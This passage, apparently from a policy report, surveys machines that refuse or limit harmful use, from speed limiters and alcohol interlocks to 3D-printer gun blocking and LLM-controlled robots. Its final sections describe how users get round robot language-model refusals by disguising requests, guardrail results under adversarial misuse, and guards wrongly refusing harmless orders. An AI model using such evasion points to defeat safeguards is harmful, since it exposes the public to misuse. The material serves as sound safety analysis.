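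The carmaker chooses one of four responses to speeding, which the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe* lists: a sound, a vibrating pedal, a pedal that pushes back, and speed control. The sound and the vibration start after three seconds for a driver 30% over the limit and after six seconds for one barely over it. The sound must stop within five seconds to avoid annoying the driver. A pedal that pushes back starts doing so within a second and a half and stops after 20 seconds at most.

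Of the four, only speed control restricts the car, by reducing engine power until the car is back at the limit. The driver can still override it by pressing the accelerator harder, and the regulation forbids designs that require pressing the pedal to the floor. The override lasts until the car drops back to the limit or enters a stretch with a lower one, or until the driver lifts off the pedal for more than six seconds.

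Drivers can also turn the whole system off, though it comes back on each time they start the car. Turning it off in a Tesla takes one tap on the speed-limit symbol, according to Schwarzer's *Traffic sign recognition and ISA*. The Commission allowed systems that make a noise, although the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, wanted it to allow only speed control and the pedal that pushes back. ETSC pointed to the carmakers' own survey, which found drivers 90% likely to switch off a system that made a noise.

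Lorries in the EU have a simpler limiter, which caps their speed at 90 km/h and needs no camera or map. The Commission has proposed exempting electric vans of up to 4.25 tonnes, because the weight of their batteries makes some of them subject to the cap, which makes them less attractive to buyers. ETSC (2026) opposes the exemption because a heavy van does the same damage whatever powers it.

### Accuracy and switch-off rates

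To be approved, an intelligent speed assistance (ISA) system must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a road test. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three cars for about 4,500 miles and also checked whether each showed the correct limit whenever the limit changed. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports the results.

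| Car | Correct by distance | Correct when the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The official test scores cars by distance, so a car that reads one sign correctly and then covers 20 miles of motorway is credited with 20 correct miles. The test is therefore a poor measure of whether cars read the limit correctly as they enter a village, when accuracy matters most. All three cars also showed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 15 and 100 mph. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* warns that a false limit could make a car brake or accelerate sharply if its cruise control follows the reading. With error rates like these, a speed limiter that nobody could override would be dangerous on a fast road.

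Thatcham's chief engineer for these systems says drivers switch ISA off because of its errors. But in a January 2025 survey of 1,561 British car owners, Which?'s *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend* found that 46% of people with speed assistance turned it off at least some of the time, and most of those who did said they didn't need it. Better cameras won't persuade drivers who trust their own judgment of speed to leave it on.

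Whether drivers leave speed warnings on seems to depend heavily on the kind of warning. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* looked at the settings of cars on the road in the United States and found visual speed warnings on in 71% of the cars that had them, but audible ones in only 14%. Drivers may leave visual warnings on because they are easy to ignore, so the high rate of use doesn't show that they slow anybody down. Professional drivers are more tolerant of speed assistance, or perhaps more closely supervised. In a German survey of more than 500 lorry drivers, 16% said they switched it off, according to ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey*.

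Surveys may soon matter less because the regulation required carmakers to report how much of the time or distance people drive with ISA off and how often they override it. The Commission was to receive these figures every six months for two years from July 2024. It plans to evaluate its vehicle safety rules in 2027.

### Limiters for repeat speeders

On 1 July 2026, Virginia became the first US state to let judges order a speed limiter for a reckless driver. In a demonstration for WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders*, the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down. An alarm sounded, but the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 mph on another. Unlike with the European device, the driver can't override this one by pressing harder.

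Virginia's law covers people convicted of driving at more than 100 mph, according to Land Line, a truckers' magazine. The driver pays to have the speed limiter installed. WTOP's *Virginia will be 1st state to order reckless drivers to install speed-limiting* (2025) reports that tampering can bring up to 12 months in jail and a fine of up to $2,500.

Washington state's law takes effect in January 2029. According to Axios' *Speed-limiting tech coming for high-risk drivers in Washington* (2025), offenders will be able to drive during a licence suspension if they use a speed limiter, which they may override three times a month. This is a good way to handle emergencies because a driver can speed to hospital without the car having to verify the emergency, while the monthly limit still restricts people who speed every day.

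Other states moved quickly in 2026:

- Maryland's pilot programme was due to begin in October, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers* (2026).
- Illinois passed a law in June that requires a limiter after two qualifying speeding or reckless-driving offences in 12 months, as Neveau (2026), in *New Illinois law will require speeders to install limiters in vehicles*, reports.
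- New York's measure against repeat speeders is now state law, according to *New York advocates and lawmakers honored for work on speed-limiter law* (2026). New York City's programme will start in 2027, Streetsblog NYC's *Automatic Speed Enforcement Archives* reports.

Families for Safe Streets, the campaign group behind many of these bills, counts nine jurisdictions with such laws, up from three at the start of the year (*A Record-Breaking Year*, 2026).

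Supporters compare the limiter with suspending a licence, which doesn't physically stop anybody from driving. Governing cites research suggesting that 75% of people with suspended licences drive anyway. A limiter lets them drive to work but stops them from speeding, the most dangerous thing they do. But it can only restrict people the courts have already caught. Washington passed its law after a 19-year-old driver killed four people. Fortune notes that it probably wouldn't have covered him, because he had received no speeding ticket in his two earlier crashes. Fortune also reports that companies that lobbied for alcohol interlocks are now promoting limiters.

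Virginia's programme is too new to show whether limiters reduce crashes. The closest evidence comes from interlocks, which courts and licensing agencies have imposed on drunk drivers for decades.

### Breath-alcohol interlocks

A convicted driver with an interlock has to blow into a handset before the car will start. A sensor measures the alcohol in the breath, and the device blocks the starter if the reading is above a set level, which in most US states is well below the legal limit for driving. The device also requires further samples during the journey, so a drunk driver can't get around the test by having a sober friend start the car. If the driver fails one of these later tests, the device records the failure and may sound the horn until the driver pulls over. It doesn't cut the engine, because a car that stopped in traffic could cause a crash.

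Randomised trials give the best evidence, since drivers who volunteer for an interlock may already be more careful. *Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers With Multiple Alcohol Offenses* (Beck, Rauch and colleagues, 1999) randomly assigned 1,387 Maryland drivers with several alcohol offences, all eligible to get their licences back, to an interlock programme or a control group. During the first year, 2.4% of the interlock group committed another alcohol-related traffic offence, about 64% less than the 6.7% in the control group.

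An ignition interlock stops a drunk person from starting the car it is fitted to, but it doesn't address their drinking. Elder, Voas and colleagues (2011) reviewed 15 studies in *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes*. While drivers had the device, their re-arrest rate was typically 67% lower than that of comparable offenders, but after it was removed, the two groups' rates were about the same.

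A second Maryland trial was more encouraging. Rauch, Ahlin and colleagues (2011) assigned drivers to a two-year interlock restriction and found that 36% fewer offenders broke alcohol laws during the restriction and 26% fewer in the two years after it. Using the device for longer may form a habit, although one trial isn't enough to show that. Some states now keep the interlock in place until the driver has gone several months without a failed test.

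Fewer arrests do not necessarily mean fewer deaths, so other researchers have compared deaths across states. In *Impact of State Ignition Interlock Laws on Alcohol-Involved Crash Deaths in the United States*, Kaufman and Wiebe (2016) compared 18 states that required interlocks for everyone convicted of drunk driving with 32 that did not. After adjustment, the states with the requirement had 4.7 alcohol-related crash deaths a year per 100,000 people, 15% fewer than the 5.5 in the other states. McGinty, Tung and colleagues (2017) studied a longer period in *Ignition Interlock Laws* and estimated a 7% fall in fatal crashes involving a drunk driver. States that pass strict interlock laws may also police drunk driving harder, which would make both estimates too high. But many offenders never install the device a court has ordered, so the laws have a smaller effect than they would if every offender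 complied.

*In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026), from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, gives a much bigger number. But one person can account for several blocked attempts in an evening, and most drunk journeys end without a crash.

### Section 24220 and the search for a passive sensor

Crashes involving drunk drivers killed 12,429 Americans in 2023, about 30% of all road deaths. Interlocks are used only for drivers who have already been convicted. In section 24220 of the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, Congress therefore told NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, to require detection technology in all new passenger vehicles. The technology must work passively, without requiring the driver to blow into a device. It must measure blood alcohol or monitor the driver for signs of impairment, and "prevent or limit" the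 car's operation if it detects impairment.

NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), its latest report to Congress, describes the main ways of doing this:

- A breath sensor in the cabin measures alcohol in the air the driver exhales.
- A touch sensor, perhaps on the start button, shines light into a finger and measures how the tissue absorbs it.
- A camera watches the driver's eyes and face.
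- Software looks for swerving and other signs in the way the car moves.

A government and industry partnership has worked on the breath and touch sensors since 2008, but no car in production can passively detect whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. Cameras that detect drowsiness and inattention are already common. Because they detect the effects of impairment rather than its cause, they may not be able to distinguish a drunk driver from a tired one. That may not matter if both are unsafe, but a restriction that also stops tired people would affect far more drivers. NHTSA left drugs out of *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), its first formal request for public comment on the rule, because the technology for detecting them was too immature.

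The final rule was due on 15 November 2024. Congress allowed up to three more years, until November 2027, if the technology could not yet meet the usual legal tests for a safety standard. NHTSA received more than 3,000 comments but has not proposed a rule, and its February 2026 report gives no date for one. The agency says it remains committed to issuing the standard and that little has changed since its previous report in December 2024.

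NHTSA's slow rulemaking adds to the delay caused by immature sensors. By 2022, the agency had finished only six of the 22 rules Congress ordered between 2012 and 2015, and all six were late. Its staff fell from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). Unlike New Jersey, Congress set a fixed date, but it did so before anyone had finished the technology.

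Opponents call the requirement a "kill switch", which suggests that an official could turn a car off from a distance. The statute's definition describes a car that makes the decision itself. It doesn't mention remote control, but it doesn't rule out a connection either. On 22 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, that would have cut off money for the rule (Hoodline, 2026). Opponents have also proposed a bill to undo it, called the No Kill Switches in Cars Act.

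The Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready* argues on more practical grounds that simpler measures would do more for the money than a technology that doesn't exist yet. Interlocks for convicted drivers are an obvious candidate because NHTSA considers them proven, but they can't prevent a first offence, which a passive sensor could.

### One error in a thousand trips

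Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, or 622 million a day, according to a survey NHTSA cites. The agency also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about 348,000 a day. Suppose every car had a sensor that was right 99.9% of the time for both sober and drunk drivers.

| | Trips a day | Refused | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober driver | 621.6 million | 622,000 (wrongful refusals) | 620.9 million |
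| Impaired driver | 348,000 | 347,600 | 350 (missed misuse) |

Nearly two-thirds of the refusals would be wrongful. Someone who made three trips a day would be stranded without cause about once a year. At 99.99% accuracy, wrongful refusals would fall to 62,000 a day, about 15% of all refusals.

NHTSA itself expects 99.9% accuracy to produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, fewer than the roughly 227 million the table implies. It doesn't explain its figure, which may be lower because a sensor is most likely to be wrong about people near the legal limit, and most drivers have drunk nothing. The agency says it knows of no technology that is even claimed to come close to 99.9%.

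The same sensor would cause much less trouble in the cars of convicted drunk drivers, who try to drive drunk far more often than other people do. Their convictions also give the state a reason to inconvenience them. Requiring the sensor in everyone's car risks the kind of backlash that ended the 1974 seat-belt interlock.

Instead of perfecting the sensor, regulators could let the car restrict driving rather than refuse it. The law permits a car that limits its operation, so a suspected drunk driver might be able to drive home at 20 mph, although a drunk driver at that speed can still kill a pedestrian. NHTSA warns that stopping in the lane could also be dangerous if the car detects impairment only once it is moving. Another option is to reward carmakers rather than compel them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety will count features against impaired driving towards its top safety award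 by 2030.

### Vehicles used as weapons

Automatic emergency braking might stop a sober driver from ramming a crowd at a legal speed, which neither ISA nor an alcohol sensor would do. It uses radar or cameras to estimate when the vehicle will hit something ahead, and brakes if the driver doesn't react.

On 19 December 2016, a man shot a lorry driver in Berlin, took the lorry and drove it into a Christmas market. He killed 12 people, including the lorry driver. The broadcasters NDR and WDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that the automatic brakes stopped the lorry after 70 to 80 metres. In Nice five months earlier, an attacker had driven a lorry for well over a kilometre and killed 86 people. The two attacks differed in many other ways, but the braking very probably saved lives in Berlin.

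It was also partly luck, because European rules at the time required lorry systems to brake for other vehicles but not for pedestrians. The rules also let the driver cancel the braking with a deliberate action such as flooring the accelerator. Engineers include this override because the system is meant to help inattentive drivers and may mistake a harmless object for an obstacle. An attacker who knows about it can use it too. In January 2025, a man killed 14 people in New Orleans with a rented Ford F-150 Lightning, a pickup sold with automatic braking that can detect pedestrians.

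Newer systems have to detect people as well as vehicles. A US rule requires automatic braking that responds to a vehicle ahead at up to 90 mph and to a pedestrian at up to 45 mph. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that NHTSA proposed in November 2026 to move the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 because the technology had progressed less than expected. NHTSA wrote the rule to prevent accidents, and an attack would place different demands on the braking system.

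To stop an attacker, a designer would have to weaken the override when people are ahead, which might trap a driver fleeing an armed mob. One compromise would limit the vehicle to walking pace, rather than stop it, whenever it detects a crowd in its path. The driver could still push slowly through, and very few people have a good reason to drive into a crowd any faster.

After a man drove a stolen lorry down a Stockholm shopping street in April 2017 and killed five people, the Swedish government asked its transport agency to test geofencing, which restricts vehicles by location, in cities. A lorry inside a set boundary could go no faster than a set speed. Geofencing suits a pedestrian street better than most places where it is used on drones, because delivery lorries need to enter the street but don't need to go fast. An attacker could still choose an older vehicle without the equipment.

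### The driverless car with a bomb aboard

A passenger in a driverless car with no steering wheel or pedals can't aim it at a crowd. The passenger names a destination, and the software decides how to get there while avoiding people. An attacker would have to alter the software or deceive the sensors. Driverless cars with a steering wheel lack this protection whenever the passenger can take over.

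But rules about how a car moves don't prevent attacks in which the harm comes from its cargo. If somebody loads a driverless car with explosives and sends it to a busy station, the car can keep to the speed limit, brake for pedestrians and stop in a permitted place. Rules that would have prevented a ramming then help the bomb reach its target. In an internal report that the *Guardian* obtained in 2014, the FBI warned that criminals might use self-driving cars in this way. Automation also makes such an attack easier, because the attacker doesn't have to be in the car or find a driver willing to die.

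Other restrictions would prevent some of these trips, but each has an obvious gap. An identity check would record who ordered the car, which might deter an attacker who hopes to escape, but not one using a stolen account. A geofence could keep unoccupied cars away from a parliament, but hardly from every busy street. A weight sensor can't distinguish explosives from bags of cement. Requiring a passenger whenever a car carries cargo would stop the attack as described, but it would also end deliveries by unoccupied cars.

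A chemical sensor comes closest to detecting the danger itself, but sealed packaging can defeat it, and the false alarms would be hard to manage. In a city with a million driverless deliveries a day, a sensor that wrongly reacted to one in 1,000 would raise 365,000 false alarms a year, perhaps in a year with no bombs at all. Police could not treat each alarm as an attack. A delivery company could respond more mildly, such as by sending the car to a depot where somebody opens the boot, provided the depot is well away from other people.

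## Robots that judge what an order is for

A machine can refuse a harmful job most easily when the object involved carries a mark made for machines to detect. Banknotes carry such a mark, so a colour copier can refuse to copy them. Gun parts have no such mark, and neither does the purpose of an order. A robot told to "carry this can to the back door" would have to infer what the order is for.

### Copiers and banknotes

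In early 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer security researcher, was experimenting with a Xerox colour copier that refused to copy banknotes. He traced the refusal to a pattern of small rings on the 10-euro note. Central banks around the world have printed this pattern on their notes since about 1996, but have never officially mentioned it.

A second system covers personal computers. In March 2004 central banks announced that they had developed the Counterfeit Deterrence System, which stops computers and imaging tools from capturing or reproducing a protected note (Bank for International Settlements, *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting*). Currency News reports that the system relies on a digital watermark, a signal that the banks embed in the note's artwork. GCN, a trade publication for government technology staff, reported in 2004 that Adobe had added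 the detection to its image editor Photoshop and that many colour copiers already had it.

No general law forced companies to do this. Leading manufacturers adopted the system voluntarily, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the CBCDG, the group of 35 central banks behind the system. A confidential draft, *Basic statement about companies deploying CDS* (2008), includes all the major inkjet printer makers among the cooperating companies.

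Banknote News describes a growing number of collectors who can't scan modern notes, although the central banks say that consumers will notice no difference in how their equipment performs. The software blocks collectors and counterfeiters alike because it checks only for the mark. The banks can tolerate this error because few people need a sharp copy of a banknote, and those who do lose little without one. They also don't rely on the software alone, since shopkeepers can still check a note's other security features.

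### Gun parts and 3D printers

A 3D printer builds an object in layers from a digital design, and some people use one to make guns without serial numbers. Lieb (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* that police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. These figures don't show how many of the guns were made with printers.

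The banknote system was an obvious model for blocking 3D-printed guns. GNET (2024), a research network that studies extremism and technology, suggested that slicers, the programs that turn a design into instructions for the printer, could recognise known gun files and refuse to process them. It added that this would be much harder with open-source slicers, because anyone can change their code.

In 2025 New York officials mostly targeted design files for 3D-printed guns and relied on requests. Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, urged the Chinese printer maker Creality in a letter to add safeguards (Davenport, 2025, *Manhattan DA calls on 3D printing companies*). He also asked companies to take gun designs offline, which his office conceded would not stop homemade guns, according to ABC7 New York's *Gov. Hochul proposes first-of-its-kind legislation to prevent 3D printers from manufacturing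 guns*. A bill before the New York State Senate that year would have punished people for intentionally sharing the files. In 2026 several states considered restricting the printers themselves.

| State | What the measure does | Status | When printers without blocking become illegal to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Requires printers to check every job for guns and gun parts | Signed 27 May 2026 | About 2029, or later if a working group finds the technology infeasible |
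| California | Requires the same once an industry standard exists | Signed 26 September 2026 | Between 2028 and 2032, or never |
| Washington (HB 2321) | Would have required blocking that skilled users can't defeat | Died 12 March 2026 | 1 July 2027, had it passed |
| Colorado | Prohibits people from printing guns | Signed 4 May 2026 | No such rule |

The New York date follows from the steps in the statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*. Officials have 90 days to convene a working group, which has a year to recommend standards, and the state then has nine months to issue rules. The sales ban begins a year after that, under the New York State Senate's *Section 396-EEEE* (2026). LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026) lists the bill's signing date.

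New York's law covers milling machines that cut metal as well as printers that add plastic, and it defines illegal parts to include an unfinished frame or any "major component of a firearm". The printer must refuse every job that an algorithm has not checked and cleared, so if the check runs on a remote server and the connection drops, the printer will presumably print nothing. To help developers, the state may build a private library of gun designs, including scans of guns that police have seized. A gunsmith with state and federal licences may buy an unrestricted machine only with the attorney general's written permission.

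California's new law does not yet stop any weapons, although *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, as saying that it "stops these weapons at the source". Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state's justice department must check every three months, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM International, a standards organisation, has published a standard for blocking technology. If one exists and shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to publish its own requirements, and the sales ban follows a year later. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

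Earlier drafts, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), had set the ban for 2029, created a public list of approved printers and made it a crime to disable the blocking in order to make guns, but legislators removed all three provisions. Waiting for proof that the technology works avoids the mistake New Jersey made in 2002, when it legislated for smart guns before anyone had finished one. But manufacturers commonly help to write ASTM standards, and printer makers who oppose the ban now have a reason not to help write this one.

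Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026) gave the most detail on how blocking would work. It allowed three designs: the printer could check each job itself, accept jobs only from a single slicer that does the checking, or accept jobs from several approved slicers that prove their identity with a digital signature. The bill died in March, according to BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026). Twelve days later the governor signed a related bill, HB 2320, which NRA-ILA's *Washington* (2026) describes as placing severe restrictions on 3D printers. Colorado chose ordinary criminal law instead. Colorado House Democrats' *CO Dems’ Bill to Prohibit 3D Printing of Ghost Guns* (2026) presents the state's new law as a way to stop people from avoiding background checks.

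### Whether a printer can recognise a gun part

Most 3D printers receive a list of movements rather than a picture of the object. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reports that one simple rectangular part took 173,490 lines of instructions. EFF says the small computer inside many printers could never rebuild the shape from those lines and compare it with a library. The manufacturer would therefore have to upload every job to a server, which exposes private designs, or tie the printer to one slicer, the software that generates the instructions, which lets the manufacturer control what else its customers can do.

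Comparing shapes is the more mature part of the problem. An employee of Physna, which sells the technology, told Lieb that geometric search "is ready to be applied to this problem". That may be true for exact copies of popular gun designs. But nobody controls what every gun part looks like, as central banks do for banknotes. EFF argues that an unlimited number of designs can perform a gun's few mechanical functions, and that people can alter or split a file until it no longer matches.

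A detector that accepts looser matches will flag more altered designs, but also more innocent ones. Rory Mir of EFF gave Lieb the examples of ordinary pipes and an S-shaped wall hanger, which can resemble a part that turns a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun. EFF also cites toys and film props. California exempts printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry, but not printers that parents use to make toys.

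A printer that screens for gun parts could wrongly refuse many jobs, because almost all print jobs are harmless. Li, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing*, trained a neural network on 61,340 tiny images made from 3D models of guns and other objects, and it classified 98.16% correctly. That figure is overall accuracy, not a false-alarm rate, and detectors have improved since. Suppose, though, that a detector wrongly refused 1.84% of harmless jobs and that one job in 100,000 was a gun part. In a million jobs, it would refuse about 18,400 harmless ones and at most ten gun parts. A detector with a hundredth of that error rate would still refuse about 184 harmless jobs.

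A wrongly refused print usually delays somebody by an afternoon, so society can tolerate far more of these errors than it could with a gun that won't fire, provided users can get mistakes corrected quickly. Neither the New York nor the California statute provides an appeal for a refused job or caps the rate of wrongful refusals, although the officials who write the detailed standards could add both.

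The best argument for blocking is that it could stop people who would download a well-known design and press print. Everytown's *Leading the Way* (2026) says police are recovering more printed guns and illegal parts across California. Everytown, a gun-control group, stresses that printers let people who can't legally buy guns, such as children and convicted felons, make them. Many of those people may lack the skill or patience to alter a file to get past the block. Engine immobilisers similarly stopped joyriders better than professional thieves.

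The restriction is easier to avoid than an immobiliser, though. More than three million 3D printers already exist, and EFF notes that anybody can build another from widely available equipment. One skilled person can alter a design and share it with everybody, whereas a skilled car thief has to steal each car. *3D Printer Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026), a short essay by a well-known security expert, compares the idea with the software locks that were supposed to stop people copying music and films. Even the head of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both states' legislation, told Lieb that "it's not going to work". Blocking will probably deter some casual users, but nobody has counted how many people who print guns are casual users.

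### Weapons on general-purpose robots

In October 2022 the robotics companies Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. They promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so, to review customers' intended uses when possible, and to "explore" technical features that could reduce the risk. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

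The promise not to arm robots binds only the companies that signed it. Ghost Robotics, an American company that did not sign, has let partners mount rifles on its four-legged robots. In May 2024 Chinese soldiers showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during exercises with Cambodia. Observers thought it looked like a Unitree model, and Unitree said it did not sell to the Chinese military. Even if a company keeps its promise, others can arm its robots, because anybody can resell a robot that costs a few thousand dollars.

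Boston Dynamics also supported a Massachusetts bill, introduced in 2023, to restrict armed robots. None of the six companies appears to have announced a robot that shuts down when it detects a mounted weapon.

A robot that recognises a weapon mounted on its back is harder to build than a copier that recognises money, but probably easier than a printer that recognises gun parts. The robot can measure the weight of its load and how it shifts, and its cameras may capture part of it. But a rifle and a surveying instrument can weigh the same, and the robot can detect recoil only after the first shot.

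A designer could instead mark what is permitted. The robot would accept only attachments that carry a digital certificate from an approved maker, and would refuse to walk with anything else plugged in. Nobody would have to list every possible weapon. This would annoy researchers who build their own instruments, and it would fail against a gun that is strapped on and fired by a separate radio, since the gun never plugs into the robot. The same method is useless for 3D printers, which people buy to make things that nobody has approved in advance.

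### A gun that reasons about ethics

Recognising a weapon does not establish whether its use is wrong. In 2021, Bringsjord and colleagues proposed an AI that guards guns and uses logic to decide this. In their imagined version of the 2019 mass shooting in El Paso, Texas, the AI concludes that the attacker is not acting in self-defence and locks his rifle while he is in the car park. It also alerts the Texas Rangers, whose own guns keep working.

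To decide which shots to allow, the AI uses the doctrine of double effect, an old principle in ethics for acts that have both good and bad results. Under their version, an act is permissible if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The act is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a set amount.
3. The person intends the good effects and only those.
4. The person does not intend any of the bad effects.
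5. The bad effects are not the means of bringing about the good ones.
6. If there are bad effects, the person would rather not be in a situation that requires the act.

Four of the six concern a person's state of mind or the structure of a plan, which a gun's sensors cannot detect. The fifth is difficult even for philosophers. When an officer shoots an attacker, the officer needs the attacker to stop, not to die, so a defender of the doctrine can call the death a side effect. But the bullet stops the attacker by wounding him, and a critic can call the wound a means. Whoever describes the act for the computer decides between these views before the computer starts reasoning.

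Bringsjord and colleagues ran two simulations with a theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof from given premises. One premise was that killing is wrong because it prevents the victim from reaching any future goal. In the first simulation, the program took less than a second to find the proof that locks the attacker's gun. In the second, it took three seconds to prove that a gun must not lock when firing it would kill one attacker and save four officers.

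The rule depends on a definition of what it means for one person to prevent another from reaching a goal. For an attacker and a shopper, it requires all of the following:

- The attacker knows that the shopper wants something, such as to get home, and intends to achieve it.
- The attacker knows that the shopper will do something that achieves it unless somebody interferes.
- The attacker knows that shooting will prevent this.
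- The attacker shoots.

The program therefore receives two people's mental states as input. Proving that a murderer's gun should lock is easy when the input already includes the fact that its user is committing murder. The paper requires a real system to learn a person's intentions but describes no sensor or method for doing so.

Missing facts would also make such a gun lock too often. In the first simulation, the gun stays locked unless the program can prove that the double-effect conditions justify the shot. That default is sensible against a mass shooter, but it would also lock the gun of a homeowner in a dark hallway if the AI couldn't establish who the other person was, what that person intended or whether the homeowner wished to avoid shooting. Even with every fact supplied, the program takes three seconds, 12 times the quarter of a second that Sandia National Laboratories wanted for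 a police gun in 1996, though faster computers could fix the delay.

Another dispute is over whose ethics the gun would apply. Bringsjord and colleagues prefer an ethical test to a purely legal one because some countries' laws depart wildly from what they call standard Western ethical theories. They have a point, since a gun that checked only the law would still fire for a government that had legalised murder. But the law is easier for a buyer to look up than the moral theory programmed into a gun, and people who share the same laws disagree about when killing is justified. The paper notes that the same software could enforce only the law, which seems the more realistic choice.

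They also consider the objection that criminals would use guns without the AI. They propose putting AI elsewhere too, so that in a city full of sensors it could detect armed men on their way to an attack and intervene. This would also address the problem of missing facts, because the system could follow people before they reached for a weapon. But the system would be watching everyone, and gun owners who already fear a pistol that reports on them would have far more to object to.

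### The ethical governor

The problem is easier for military robots, because the machine chooses the action it has to judge. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described a component that sits between a robot's decision to fire and the weapon. They named it after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine from running too fast.

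The governor turns the proposed attack and the available evidence into logical statements and checks them against rules drawn from the laws of war and the mission's orders. It permits the attack only if no rule prohibits it and at least one requires it. It then searches for a weapon and aim that keep the expected harm to civilians and their property in proportion to the target's military value. If it finds none, the robot does not fire.

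One of their simulations was based on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, in which American forces saw a gathering of Taliban fighters at a funeral and did not attack. The simulated drone found a similar group in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the strike because of the location.

This design has to infer much less about people's intentions than the ethical gun lock does. The robot's software holds its plan, a cemetery is on the map, and engineers can tabulate a bomb's blast radius. The design must also identify combatants, but the simulation supplied that information. A real drone would have to distinguish a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or a wounded soldier from one lying in ambush. The governor also can't detect whether a commander has deliberately labelled innocent people as targets. It can refuse an unlawful attack only if the information it receives makes the attack look unlawful.

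### Where a robot's refusal can sit

Household and factory robots increasingly take orders in ordinary language, and designers can put the refusal in three places.

A language model that plans the robot's work can decline a harmful order, as a chatbot declines to write something dangerous. This takes little extra work because the training already exists, and the model can explain its reasons or ask a question. But this method gives no protection if the model misjudges the order, and some robot models output only movements and can't decline anything.

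A separate checker can examine the order, the plan or the camera image before the robot moves. Google DeepMind took this approach in AutoRT, a 2024 system in which a language model proposed tasks for a group of robots. The company gave the model a written "robot constitution" that prohibited tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. Such rules are easy to apply because they name kinds of objects, but they would also stop a kitchen robot from doing harmless tasks such as cutting bread.

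More elaborate checkers take the robot's surroundings into account. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) used a protected language model to turn general safety rules into precise ones for the scene around the robot, such as keeping out of a particular doorway. A second program then altered any plan that broke those rules. Against deliberate attempts to misuse the robot, this cut the share of unsafe plans it carried out from 92% to below 2.5%. However, the checker needs an accurate description of the scene, and it assesses only the robot's plan, not what the user will do afterwards.

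The motion controller, which sends commands to the motors, can enforce limits on speed, force and distance from people. It responds fastest and works whatever the language model outputs, but it is the least able to detect misuse. A force limit will keep a robot from crushing a hand but not from giving a knife to an angry person. Similarly, the controller can't tell pouring bleach into a bucket of water from pouring it into ammonia, because both take the same movement.

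These layers guard against different failures, so a well-designed robot would have all of them. People can often get around a language model's refusals by disguising what they want.

### How often robots refuse

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* to test whether models can judge what a robot should do. They built the questions partly from hospital injury reports and from images of real scenes that they altered to contain a hazard. The best score, 84.3% agreement with human judgments, came from a model using a constitution generated by software. That figure doesn't separate mistakes that permitted harm from mistakes that forbade something harmless. It also measures only how models answer questions, and models often act differently when they control a robot.

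SafeAgentBench, by Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024), has the models plan and act in a simulated home. Its 750 tasks include hazardous ones and safe ones for comparison. The agent that refused most often rejected only 10% of the hazardous tasks when the instructions were detailed. Adding a safety check made agents refuse more of the hazardous tasks, but they also began to refuse some safe ones.

In 2026, Sun and colleagues tested newer models, and the leading ones still accepted most unsafe requests when they controlled a robot. The study used only unsafe requests, so a robot that refused everything would have earned a perfect score.

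Karne and Balaji's test of text guards, also from 2026, measured both missed harm and wrongful refusals. If a household gave its robot 50 orders a day, the guards at their more lenient settings would wrongly refuse about one of them. At the settings most guards needed to catch more than half of the implied harm, they would wrongly refuse about five. Many owners would switch off a guard that interrupted them less often than that, as drivers do with speed warnings.

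None of these tests shows how often a robot would refuse a real criminal, because the harmful orders in them contain clues, in the wording or the scene, that a criminal has good reason to leave out. Researchers include the clues because without them no human could judge whether the robot responded correctly.

### A can of fuel and the back door

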